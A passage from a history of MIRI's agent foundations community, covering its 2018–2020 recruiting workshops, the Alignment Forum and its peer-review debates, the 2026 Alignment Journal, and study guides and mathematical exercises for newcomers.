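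Eight hires is close to the target of ten, but not all of them worked on the new projects. Kmett had his own projects, and Hubinger continued his research on inner alignment. MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly. MIRI (2018) told prospective donors that it found those researchers mostly as it had before, through LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, MIRIx groups, visits and the summer program.

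### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur Milchior, a French researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines), came to AIRCS as an internship applicant and later described the experience publicly. In February 2019, Yudkowsky had shared a message in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior was not quite an effective altruist or a software engineer, and he did not know what MIRI's programmers did, but he decided to apply.

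He took an online quiz from Triplebyte and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, one about his background and one about computer science. MIRI invited him to a workshop and asked him to complete a programming task over two days. The pay for the task astonished him, since he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student makes in a day. He did well on the task, as Shlegeris had expected.

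The workshop was harder for him. In CFAR's exercises, participants had to work on a real personal problem, and one of Milchior's biggest problems was that he needed a job. The instructor helping him might have a say in whether he got one. The workshop also included several sessions of "circling", in which a group talks about what each person is feeling at that moment. Milchior understood that he was supposed to be as honest as possible, in front of people who were considering him for an internship. He had to fill in a feedback form on the workshop before he knew the result of his application.

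During a trip to the beach he told Shlegeris how awkward this was and suggested that MIRI warn applicants about it. He added that it would be easier if he already had an answer, but quickly said he wasn't asking for one. He later wrote that this was not quite honest. He was fairly sure he would be rejected and would have preferred to know, but feared that asking would hurt his chances. A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead for the time being.

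Shlegeris replied publicly that he thought Milchior had misunderstood several things people said, and that "as honest as possible" was a poor description of circling. He believed he had warned applicants that the situation could be awkward, and Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten the warning. But Shlegeris agreed that the workshop had made the difference. Before it, he had guessed that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away. He had taken a chance and invited him anyway because he thought him very smart, but it had not worked out.

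Milchior answered that this guess was what he would have liked to know beforehand. To him it was obvious that most employers would want some background in the subject, but MIRI seemed so unusual that he thought it might be looking for good programmers who could learn the rest later. His assumption was reasonable, since Soares had written publicly that applicants needed no research experience. But Soares also wanted people who took the problem seriously, and in 2017 MIRI had named "value alignment" and programming ability as the two main things it looked for in engineers.

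Salamon said that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program and that its organizers hoped participants would go on to many different careers in AI safety. She found Milchior's discomfort understandable and said the staff were slowly making small changes to the format. Milchior had the impression that participants were not supposed to discuss the details of AI risk with anyone who had not asked. Salamon said she had not meant this as a rule, though she usually followed it herself because a frightening subject is easier to take in at one's own pace.

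### Whether the workshop made the case for AI risk

Milchior also left unconvinced that AI was as dangerous as the staff believed. In one talk, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains and machines and asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 simple operations a second, a rough and disputed figure, then the fastest supercomputer of 2019, which could do more than 10^17, had the computing power of over a hundred brains. By the same reasoning, a much larger computer could one day simulate the whole evolution of life, including the evolution of intelligence.

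Milchior objected in the session that one would also have to simulate the brains' surroundings and interactions. His deeper objection, which he kept to himself, came from teaching beginners to program. Programs do not work by default, and people with enough computing power may still not know what to write. This is a good objection to the claim that powerful AI must arrive as soon as the hardware does. It is weaker against machine learning, in which a programmer writes a training procedure and the computer finds most of the solution.

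After a class on double crux, Milchior and a staff member tried to find out where they disagreed. Milchior was much more pessimistic about research. He thought AI might need fundamental discoveries that would take decades, which companies would not pay for and universities could no longer afford. One of the staff thought fewer than ten breakthroughs remained. Milchior seems to have underestimated what companies would spend, although they have put most of the money into scaling up methods that already worked rather than into the basic science he had in mind. As CFAR intended, the two used the exercise to find the point on which their disagreement depended, but they could not settle it that way.

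A MIRI staff member told Milchior that his questions meant he did not really understand the risks, but a reader of his account thought he had understood the arguments well and paid unusual attention to detail. If MIRI treated doubts like his as a lack of understanding, its hiring would tend to exclude the people most likely to notice mistakes in its reasoning. The lawyer who criticized CFAR's change of focus in 2016 had worried about something similar. But it would be strange to hire someone for a project they consider unnecessary, and Milchior himself found MIRI's decision unsurprising.

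He also never learned what he would have done as an employee. He wanted to ask why MIRI needed developers, but by then he thought it would be in bad taste. When he asked a staff member how to help with AI safety, the staff member suggested that he read the Alignment Forum and write down any ideas he had. That was sensible advice for a mathematician, but MIRI was recruiting programmers for projects it did not describe there.

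It is unclear how typical Milchior's experience was. MIRI reported that participants really enjoyed the workshops, and one member of the LessWrong team thought most people at such events managed to ignore the effect on their job prospects. Milchior also liked much of his stay, especially the technical conversations, and said he had not meant his account as a complaint. But people who hope to be hired have a reason not to complain, and when he wrote his replies, almost everyone who had commented worked for LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR.

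### The end of the hiring push

The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic made it unsafe to fly 15 strangers to a shared house. In March 2020, MIRI responded by moving most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups.

At the end of 2019, Soares reported that the research was making steady progress, though more slowly than he had expected. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted him as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because the researchers carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon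 powerful AI might arrive.

In 2018 Soares argued that more engineers would mean faster progress, and MIRI hired nearly as many people as it planned to. His later list of possible causes of the research's failure does not include a shortage of staff. The engineers may well have helped the researchers build and test their ideas sooner, and so give up on them sooner, but they could not supply the missing theory. So little of the work is public that outsiders cannot tell how close it came to succeeding.

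Some of the staff on these projects left MIRI, some tried to rescue the projects, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI did not name those who were leaving. Shlegeris later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, according to his website. Kmett went on to head software engineering at Groq, which makes AI chips, according to the introduction to his interview on Serokell's *Functional Futures*.

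MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. The two pieces of public work from 2020 that it found most interesting came from people it had known since its research forum. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, so the boundary depends on how one divides up the situation. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who had been a summer intern in 2018, developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when it may be that none of the possibilities one has considered is exactly right. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of the rest of its work.

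MIRI did not resume recruiting through AIRCS after the pandemic. As of 2023 it had no workshops planned, though it said it might hold more.

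## The Alignment Forum since 2018

The Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's own forum in October 2018, after a trial that began in July. Agent foundations research then shared a site with other approaches to AI safety, which brought it more readers. But much of the work remained separate from the rest of the field, and researchers kept arguing about whether forum posts were a good enough substitute for peer-reviewed papers.

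### Members and non-members

Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock developed the AI Alignment Forum. In the launch FAQ, its team estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on alignment and had no good place to talk to one another. Some sites, such as the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind, did not host discussion. On others, writers could not tell how much knowledge to assume.

The forum began with about 50 to 100 members, who worked at these companies, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and university research centers, or collaborated with people there. Only members could post and comment directly. The developers planned to let one person each at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Russell's center at Berkeley invite new members, and expected membership to grow slowly.

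Everything a member writes on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. Members can also promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the forum, where their authors can then reply to what members say about them. During the trial, only administrators could promote posts and comments, according to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. Habryka added that the system would automatically suggest people to the moderators as possible members if their writing was often promoted and scored well with existing members.

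On MIRI's forum, the public could not see a newcomer's link until two members liked it. Under the new system, LessWrong readers could see and discuss a newcomer's post immediately, even if no member ever promoted it. This removed one of the main reasons for newcomers to give up.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate scores. If a post earns 80 points, 15 of them from the forum's members, LessWrong shows both numbers and the forum shows only the 15. Arnold wanted the forum's score to reflect what technical researchers thought of a post, since a good joke or a popular opinion can earn many points on a general site.

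In August 2021 the administrators made it easier to submit work by letting non-members send posts straight to the forum. Non-members would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence explaining any rejection, and their posts appeared on LessWrong while they waited. Membership was still hard to get, and *Welcome & FAQ!* warns that even people who do very good alignment work for a living may not qualify, because members choose what appears on the forum and several of them must first be excited about a candidate's work. The forum had only 50 to 100 members in 2021, though several hundred people had contributed, so many contributors' posts presumably reached it through promotion.

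### What the first members wanted

Before the launch, the developers asked the people they had invited to the trial what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. The developers asked them to imagine seeing one post a day and to score how often each type should appear. A score of 1 meant once a year, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Type of post | Average score |
| --- | --- |
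| Theoretical research, as at MIRI or Russell's center | 4.4 |
| Machine learning research, as at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of methods and assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work only loosely related to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
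| Ordinary forecasting of when powerful AI will arrive | 2.2 |

Theory came first, but its lead of 0.2 among 34 people means little. Machine learning did almost as well, which is more telling because MIRI's forum had kept part of it out in 2015. Many of the same people evidently wanted both.

The developers also asked whether the link to LessWrong would make people contribute less or more, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. This doesn't necessarily contradict MIRI's old worry that LessWrong put serious researchers off, because Fallenstein had been thinking of academics who visited LessWrong and were puzzled by what they found, and such people were less likely to be on the developers' list of invitees.

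The original 34 contributors predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By 2021 the forum had received roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or about two posts and eight or nine comments a day. Those totals include the work of several hundred contributors, so they do not show whether the original 34 wrote as much as they predicted.

### What agent foundations gained and lost

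Agent foundations was prominent on the forum from the start. Garrabrant and Demski's introduction to embedded agency opened the forum, and most of the six new forum posts that MIRI listed in its newsletter at the launch were on decision theory or related mathematics, including "In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games". By 2021 the first part of the introduction was among the forum's highest-rated posts, alongside two posts on how AI might develop and go wrong. When members later voted on the best posts of 2021, Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets", a new mathematical treatment of time and causation, was among the top five. Researchers at AI companies could now come across such work without going to a separate site.

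Arnold had also hoped that people from different schools would talk to one another. The best evidence on this comes from *Researching Alignment Research* by Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022). They collected alignment research from the forum and from arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review. A language model turned each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists, and an algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups. After skimming the articles in each group, they named the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. "Agent alignment" here means work on systems trained by trial and error to act in some environment, while agent foundations belongs to alignment foundations.

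The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, and its articles appeared mostly on the forum. It lay well apart from the more applied groups on Kirchner and colleagues' map of the articles, and its authorship was the most concentrated in a few people. Kirchner and colleagues concluded that this research was important but insular.

The map shows only how similar texts are, and two researchers can read each other carefully and still write about different things. Kirchner and colleagues warned that formatting differences between forum posts and arXiv papers may have affected the results. Since foundations research was mostly on the forum, part of its distance from the other groups could come from the way people write posts. The first collection had also missed many recent arXiv papers. After the team trained a program to find them, the new papers seemed to fill some of the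 gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. Still, nearly four years after the launch, agent foundations and applied research had not joined in one conversation, even though they shared a site.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), by other researchers, uses the same five groups. It puts agent foundations in the foundational group, along with newer programs such as "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much of the forum is about agent foundations today.

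The move also revived the old problem that LessWrong could put off outside researchers. In a discussion of the forum's design, one critic said that outsiders could share ideas only by posting on a website about "rationality" and hoping that a member would promote the post. They would first have to find out what rationality had to do with alignment. The critic still found it plausible that the forum would never have attracted enough people to work without LessWrong. That seems right, given how few outsiders MIRI's separate forum had attracted.

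### Whether a post can replace a paper

The developers wrote in the launch FAQ that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but they now thought a forum could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review. In the 2021 version of the FAQ, they explained that researchers could publish immediately, share work through links, and rate its quality by voting.

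Voting is a weak form of review, because readers can vote for a post they like without checking its proof. The developers also invited a mixture of material, welcoming anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab. One participant in a discussion of the forum said it matters whether one compares it to conference proceedings or to conversations around a poster. Nobody expects conversations to be refereed, but people also use the posts as a permanent record.

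Researchers cite posts much as they cite papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites forum posts from 2020 and 2022 and a LessWrong post from 2019 alongside arXiv papers. It also cites an April 2026 entry on one researcher's "shortform", a page for notes too brief to be posts. A reader who follows such a reference finds the argument and its comments but may not know whether any expert examined it closely.

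In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to provide the missing scrutiny by reviewing forum posts themselves. They wrote in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* that they wanted to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like. One reader asked whether they had the authors' permission, since academic reviews are usually private and the prospect of a public one might discourage people from writing. The reply was that anyone who publishes openly should value a thoughtful review, but that it would be good to warn authors beforehand.

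One of the forum's developers later tried to recruit more reviewers. LessWrong already held an annual review in which users nominate, discuss and vote on older posts, and the nominees from 2021 included 88 alignment posts. *Review AI Alignment posts* asked researchers to review them. The developer had heard from many researchers who wanted more review in the field, but had hesitated to set up anything official because alignment researchers had no shared standards of quality.

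Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was among the people named as wanting more review, but he replied that he had mixed feelings. He agreed that much alignment work was confused or made claims without supporting arguments. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he did not expect. He predicted that they would repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and neglect to comment on the details, which he would find more useful. Shlegeris, who had run MIRI's recruiting workshops, said he felt the same way.

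Another commenter pointed out that reviewers don't need to reason better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed but kept his prediction. He already sent authors private comments on their papers, and he estimated that making such comments suitable for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

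Someone also suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the research was worth doing and the other on its details. This person thought that academic reviewers did both, while discussions on the forum mostly stopped at the first, but doubted that, say, a researcher in agent foundations could give detailed criticism of a paper on the inner workings of neural networks. That is a serious difficulty for a forum meant to bring the schools together, because people from the same school are the best at checking a proof but the least likely to question whether the theorem is needed.

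Seb Farquhar, who also wanted more reviewing, listed reasons why alignment researchers avoided established journals and conferences. Replies were so slow that one within four months counted as good. Few reviewers knew the subject, so reviewers were often careless or complained about side issues. Many alignment researchers had also never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept.

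Some people had told Farquhar that there was no problem to fix, since researchers were good at sending drafts to colleagues and got more comments on the forum. He doubted this because criticism from someone with a different outlook is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so people will ask for less of it than they need. Few will offer it, since giving it is also work. He worried that the community would split into cliques whose members approved of each other's work and ignored everyone else. His worry fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that a few people wrote much of the research on alignment foundations.

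A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* guessed that LessWrong was worse for AI safety research than academic publishing. They proposed structured reviews on the forum, with ratings and citations deciding which posts readers saw first. A developer acknowledged having neglected the forum's design for quite a while and said it was not working very well, though probably for other reasons. Farquhar proposed a journal that would pay reviewers and return a first set of reviews within two weeks. Others had suggested journals before, but nothing had come of it.

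### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 the researchers Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel began to set up an alignment journal. They wrote in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that it was for work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is a poor fit for a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve any score on a standard test. Most agent foundations research fits this description.

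The Alignment Journal's team wrote in its plans that online forums are fast and that a few pieces there receive deep scrutiny. But it called the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", because experts seldom look closely at anything except the most popular work. Universities also treat such reviewing as informal, so experts get no credit for it.

The team planned to pay reviewers, initially about $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that amount for an excellent review, and added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The team acknowledged that reviewers might disagree with editors about what counts as excellent, and that some people, such as certain government employees, could not accept the money.

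Each accepted paper would also come with a "reviewer abstract", in which one of the reviewers briefly explains the paper's contributions and weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers had tried this for the 2025 proceedings of ODYSSEY, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, where reviewing cost about $850 a paper.

One of the ODYSSEY papers shows what this can add to a forum post. Demski studied whether an agent following updateless decision theory would choose to keep following it or to rewrite itself. By his account, the first published proofs that the theory endorses itself appeared only in 2025, sixteen years after Dai proposed it, and they needed strong assumptions. In his new attempt, Demski had to define which decision problems are "fair", the question Fallenstein had promised to write about when MIRI's forum opened. His main result is roughly that in certain fair problems,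 an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is justified.

The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought the definition of fairness could be useful well beyond this theory. He also warned that the mathematics was dense and the assumptions strong. One assumption is that two copies of an agent that see different things can be treated as one agent that might see either. This suits updateless theories but not their rivals, so the paper can't settle which theory is right. A newcomer would need a long time to work this out from a forum post and its score.

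The Alignment Journal's September 2026 announcement lists decision theory and agent foundations among the journal's subjects. One of its senior editors is Kosoy, who published much of her early work on MIRI's forum. According to the journal, a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular AI model or dataset were removed from the paper. The editors also want negative results, including counterexamples and attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason, which agent foundations researchers have long posted on their forums. Authors must first put their work on a standard preprint server, so a forum post alone is not enough.

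In September the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is too early to say whether leading researchers will send it their best work. MacKinlay and Riedel themselves mentioned the risk that it would become a "status-chasing bottleneck". One reader thought their first announcement was written for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact", and feared that academics would feel it was not meant for them. The organizers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

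Another reader asked whether the organizers would accept very speculative philosophy. They said they could only review fields in which they had a good editor, and that a new mathematical journal might suffer if it seemed to have soft standards. The reader replied that they would submit Yudkowsky's early paper on decision theory, but probably not a set of exploratory essays on what agency is, which they considered too speculative and unclear for a journal. The reader still hoped there would be room for that kind of investigation. Such essays will probably continue to appear on the forum.

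## Research guides, reading lists and exercises for newcomers

The Alignment Forum let newcomers read research and comment on it without anyone's permission, but they still had to learn enough to understand it. No university taught agent foundations as a subject, so people who could not get to a workshop depended on what MIRI's researchers and their colleagues wrote for beginners.

### A list of courses, 2013

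In January 2013, a MIRI staff member and several interns compiled *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. The staff member had once assumed that making AI safe was mostly a programming problem, but later decided it was mostly a mathematical one. Because "study mathematics and theoretical computer science" was too vague to help anyone choose classes, the guide lists courses at four leading universities, along with online courses and textbooks, and gives a reason for each subject.

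The list covered 22 subjects, from cognitive science and the psychology of bias, through functional programming, set theory, logic, algorithms and probability, to model theory and category theory. It recommended functional programming because computers can check functional programs more easily, and the incompleteness theorems because a self-improving AI would have to find a way around them. A student taking four of these courses a term would have needed about three years.

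MIRI rarely heard from anyone who already knew most of this material, and the compilers urged such people to get in touch. A colleague explained in the comments that MIRI wanted great mathematicians, although most of its problems were still philosophical and somebody first had to turn them into mathematics. The colleague's model was Claude Shannon, who had turned the vague idea of information into a precise theory. Formal epistemology is the academic field that does this kind of work, but the two colleagues knew of no standard class or textbook they could strongly recommend, so they left it out. The list therefore taught people much less about stating MIRI's problems than about solving them. Another reader pointed out that it also lacked game theory and the study of how to combine different people's preferences.

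### Soares's research guide

By 2014 the compiler had left MIRI and the list was out of date. Soares replaced it that autumn with a guide for students and for professionals in other fields. He wrote in *MIRI Research Guide*, the version he posted on LessWrong, that the old list had covered anything somewhat relevant, while his covered only what people needed to understand MIRI's current work. He dropped quantum computing, parallel computing, numerical analysis, algorithms and, at first, machine learning.

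The remaining reading list was much shorter. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares recommended four chapters on computability and logic, five on probability, and some set theory. He then advised readers to choose one of MIRI's topics and study it in depth. The amount of preparation varied a lot by topic. Corrigibility was so new that a paper or two was enough to catch up. Self-trust required formal logic and then a series of papers, and Soares warned that some of the further technical reports did not explain their motivation well.

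He used small puzzles to show why the topics were hard. In one, a short program contains an agent that can take action One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium and high outcome respectively. The agent wants the high outcome but wrongly believes that Two leads to it, so it takes Two. Anyone reading the code would say that it should have taken Three. But the agent always takes Two, so even this simple case raises the problem of counterfactuals.

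Another puzzle concerns an AI that values only diamonds. It recognizes them by looking for carbon atoms, which are basic objects in its model of physics. Then it learns that atoms are made of protons and neutrons. Its test may find no carbon anywhere, and it may go searching for some hidden "true carbon". Its designers need it to work out that the carbon atoms it was looking for are the atoms with six protons.

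Soares asked readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". He advised them to skip what they knew, drop topics that bored them, and replace textbooks they disliked. Once they understood one topic, they could apply to a MIRI workshop, or find an open problem on MIRI's research forum, solve it and post the result. He thought the forum route was the fastest, though he admitted that posts there could be "quite opaque".

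Soares and Fallenstein argued that the topics mattered in the agenda they released soon afterwards, not in the guide itself. The agenda came with six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography of research up to January 2015. They hoped its open problems would guide researchers who wanted to start early on AI alignment. Soares told seasoned mathematicians and AI professionals to skip his guide and begin with the agenda.

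### Whether beginners needed to know practical AI

The omission of machine learning led to an argument on LessWrong. One reader, who was trying to build a generally intelligent AI at home, called himself "MIRI's nightmare scenario". He wrote that he cared enough to follow MIRI's work but found it worthless to him. He wanted the basics to include a standard AI textbook.

He based his case on a fact about search that such textbooks teach. Suppose a route has six steps with ten choices at each. Searching forward from the start means examining up to a million routes, while searching three steps forward from the start and three back from the goal means examining about 2,000. He argued that researchers should likewise work from theory toward real systems and from real systems back toward theory, or they might arrive at a theory that no real system could satisfy.

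Soares answered with the example of Shannon, who in 1950 described a procedure that would play perfect chess if a computer had unlimited time. Building a program that beat the world champion took almost another half century and required detailed practical knowledge, but Shannon had not needed that knowledge to define perfect play. MIRI was still trying to define safe behavior. Another reader replied that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, and that if practical research showed MIRI's basic picture of an agent was wrong, people who ignored that research would waste years.

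The basic picture was expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximizing the average value of some numerical score. Soares told beginners to learn this theorem because MIRI used it in all its research. In the same discussion, he put the chance that MIRI would have to abandon the expected utility framework at about 15%.

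Soares was right that people could read MIRI's papers without knowing machine learning, and MIRI, with three researchers, could not try every approach at once. But his critic had a point about how to prepare for research. Soares agreed to consider adding the textbook, and it soon appeared in the guide. After MIRI began its second research program in 2016, the guide also recommended statistics and machine learning.

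### Löb's theorem for people who can program

MIRI released LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* on 18 March 2015, the same day as its research forum (MIRI, 2015). The paper came out of a talk at a MIRIx workshop and was meant for people who had written some proofs and programs but had never studied logic. LaVictoire alternated short lessons in logic with the research that used them, so readers learned about the obstacle to self-trust right after the theorem that causes it.

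His main example was an AI called Deep Thought 1, which acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and which is considering whether to build a cleverer successor, Deep Thought 2. In the simplest version of the model, it can prove that its successor's proofs are reliable only if its own are unreliable, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Readers' questions show where the text was still too hard. One person spent 15 minutes on a single sentence, the claim that if mathematics could prove that it never proves a contradiction, it would prove one. LaVictoire explained that "2+2=5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5", because 2+2=5 is false and so the second statement is true only if 2+2=5 is not provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S, so a system that proves that 2+2=5 is unprovable will also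 prove 2+2=5.

Another reader asked why Deep Thought could not assume that its own reasoning was consistent. LaVictoire replied that this makes the system inconsistent for the reason given above, since a system with its own consistency as an axiom can prove it in one line. A different rule, to act when one can prove "if I am consistent, this will turn out well", seemed to avoid the problem. But one participant pointed out that an agent following this rule could never trust a system with stronger proofs than its own, the kind of successor it wanted to build.

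Another commenter suggested leaving the whole problem to the AI. The reply was that an AI about as clever as a person might solve it badly and accidentally change its successor's goals. The successor might then be clever enough to solve the problem properly, and would preserve the wrong goals from then on. In an hour of reading these comments, a beginner could learn about several mistaken ideas that researchers had already ruled out and that textbooks seldom mention.

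### Drawings and exercises, 2018

The agenda had presented a set of research areas, each with its own paper. MIRI describes Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* (2018) as treating these areas as different ways of attacking a single problem, embedded agency. Its four parts cover decision theory, how an agent models a world that contains it, how it hands tasks to a successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it.

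MIRI published "Embedded Agency" (2018) in installments over a week, along with a shorter version in drawings. It opens by asking the reader to imagine building a robot that must learn things its builder doesn't know, so readers read about the open questions before the logic. From March 2019, MIRI recommended it instead of Soares's guide as an introduction, and told people with a programming background that they could apply for MIRI's workshops or engineering jobs without knowing its research.

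*Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018) approaches the mathematics through problems. When people asked Garrabrant what to study for agent foundations, as they often did, he recommended the introductory class in every branch of mathematics, since he had found later classes much less helpful. He also recommended learning enough mathematics to understand every fixed point theorem, which he considered nearly the same advice because these theorems turn up in every branch.

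A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Doubling has one fixed point, 0, and adding one has none. With Eisenstat's help, Garrabrant wrote three sets of exercises on fixed points, about 30 in all, and participants in MIRI's summer program tested them. He suggested that MIRIx groups work through the exercises together, so that they would do some mathematics as well as read papers.

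### One exercise in full

One exercise in the first set is to prove that every continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point.

The tool comes from an earlier exercise about a row of dots, each colored blue or green, with the first blue and the last green. Somewhere in the row, a blue dot must come directly before a green one, because otherwise every dot would be blue, including the last.

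Mark the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Color a number blue if the function's output there is at least as large as the number, and green if it is smaller. The number 0 is blue, because no output is below 0. The number 1 is green unless the function returns 1 there, in which case 1 is a fixed point and the proof is finished. So somewhere a blue mark comes directly before a green one, perhaps at 0.5 and 0.6. Divide the gap between them into ten parts and color the new marks by the same rule. Again a blue mark comes directly before a green one, and now they are 0.01 apart.

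As this repeats forever, the pairs close in on a single number, *p*. At each blue mark the output is at least as large as the input, and since the function has no jumps, the same holds at *p*. At each green mark the output is smaller than the input, so at *p* the output cannot be larger than the input. The output at *p* is therefore *p*.

The result matters for agents that make predictions about themselves. Suppose a robot forecasts the chance that it will need to recharge tomorrow. If it expects to recharge, it saves less power today, so the forecast changes the outcome. If a forecast of *p* makes the real chance 0.2 + 0.6*p*, then a forecast of 90% makes the real chance 74%, and a forecast of 20% makes it 32%, so both are wrong. A forecast of 50% is right, because it makes the real chance 50%. The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists whenever the real chance varies continuously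 with the forecast.

A fixed-point theorem does not guarantee that there is only one fixed point. For example, a robot might go to the charging station if it is sure that it will go and stay away if it is sure that it won't. Either forecast would be accurate, even though the second could leave the robot with a flat battery. In *Fixed Point Discussion*, the commentary that follows the exercises, Garrabrant wrote that these theorems show that a fixed point exists but not where it is, and give no principled way to choose when there are several. Game theorists have the same problem when a game has several equilibria.

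The theorem also fails if the function jumps, as it does for a program that does the opposite of whatever a device predicts. The last exercises in the set deal with this by letting the function return a whole range of values at the jump, and Fallenstein's reflective oracles rely on the resulting theorem. The proof that logical inductors exist uses the simpler version for continuous functions, in many dimensions.

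The third set of exercises is about finding fixed points by repetition. If the robot starts with a forecast of 90% and keeps replacing each forecast with the real chance it produces, it gets 74%, then 64.4%, then about 58.6%. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so the forecasts approach 50%. Repetition always works when each step shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least some fixed proportion, as it does here. It also works, starting from 0, for any continuous function whose output never falls as the input rises.

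The second set is the closest to Löb's theorem. It asks the reader to write a program that prints its own code without reading it from a file. The same trick works in English, as in this instruction: Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it will write out the entire instruction. Similarly, a program can contain a complete, finite description of itself, which is part of why it makes sense to talk about a machine that reasons about its own code.

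Garrabrant acknowledged that the exercises had no direct connection with AI safety. One reader who solved some of them was glad to learn the proofs but doubted that they helped with alignment. Another got stuck on a geometry problem and hesitated to study more geometry, which seemed far from the mathematics useful for AI risk.

### Later guides by individual researchers

After 2018, individual researchers wrote the new guides for people who wanted to do work like theirs. John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who hope to work on technical problems that nobody understands yet, especially agency and AI alignment. Wentworth, who had written several posts on the 2019 writing day, warned that alignment researchers gave very different advice because they had entered the field in very different ways. His guide reflected his own path and suited theoretical work that takes models and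 mathematics from many areas.

He also wrote a post on how to become an independent researcher. He set his own agenda, published mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. MIRI recommended the post in June 2022, pointing newcomers toward a career outside the institute.

Kosoy applies learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from experience, to alignment. As more people asked her what to read, she sent them a list privately. She put off publishing it because she had not read every book on it in full and suspected that better ones existed. Eventually she decided that a flawed list was better than none and posted it as *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. It starts with general mathematics and theoretical computer science and continues with recent papers on learning by trial and error. Many of these papers prove limits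 on "regret", the difference between what a learner earns and what the best strategy would have earned.

Kosoy included *Embedded Agency* and the long paper on functional decision theory in her reading list, but put logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, under "bonus materials", so a student could begin work on her program without having studied it. In early 2024 she recorded lectures for students she was mentoring and published them as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*.

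| Guide | Reader it suited best | What the reader could do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Course list, 2013 | mathematics student with years of courses ahead | contact MIRI |
| Soares's guide, 2014 | student willing to learn logic | solve a problem from MIRI's forum |
| Löb's theorem introduction, 2015 | programmer who can write a proof | read papers on self-trust and cooperating programs |
| Fixed Point Exercises, 2018 | anyone with introductory courses in several branches of mathematics | study reflective oracles and logical induction |
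| Wentworth's guide, 2021 | someone who borrows models from many sciences, as physicists often do | start independent research |
| Kosoy's list | theoretical computer scientist | join her program |

By 2026, a beginner could also find agent foundations in general directories. *Self-study*, a list of AI safety courses and readings, includes "Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment", a guide by Alignment Ecosystem Development. The guide introduces the view that alignment will hold up against superintelligent systems only if well-specified proposals and strong theory guide it. The same page lists a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind, a much easier start for someone who has not chosen an approach. Explanations of MIRI's research for general readers remained scarce. One reader of *Strange Loops*, which connects Gödel's theorems with embedded agency, thanked the writer and regretted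 that there were so few others like it.

### Whether self-study produced researchers

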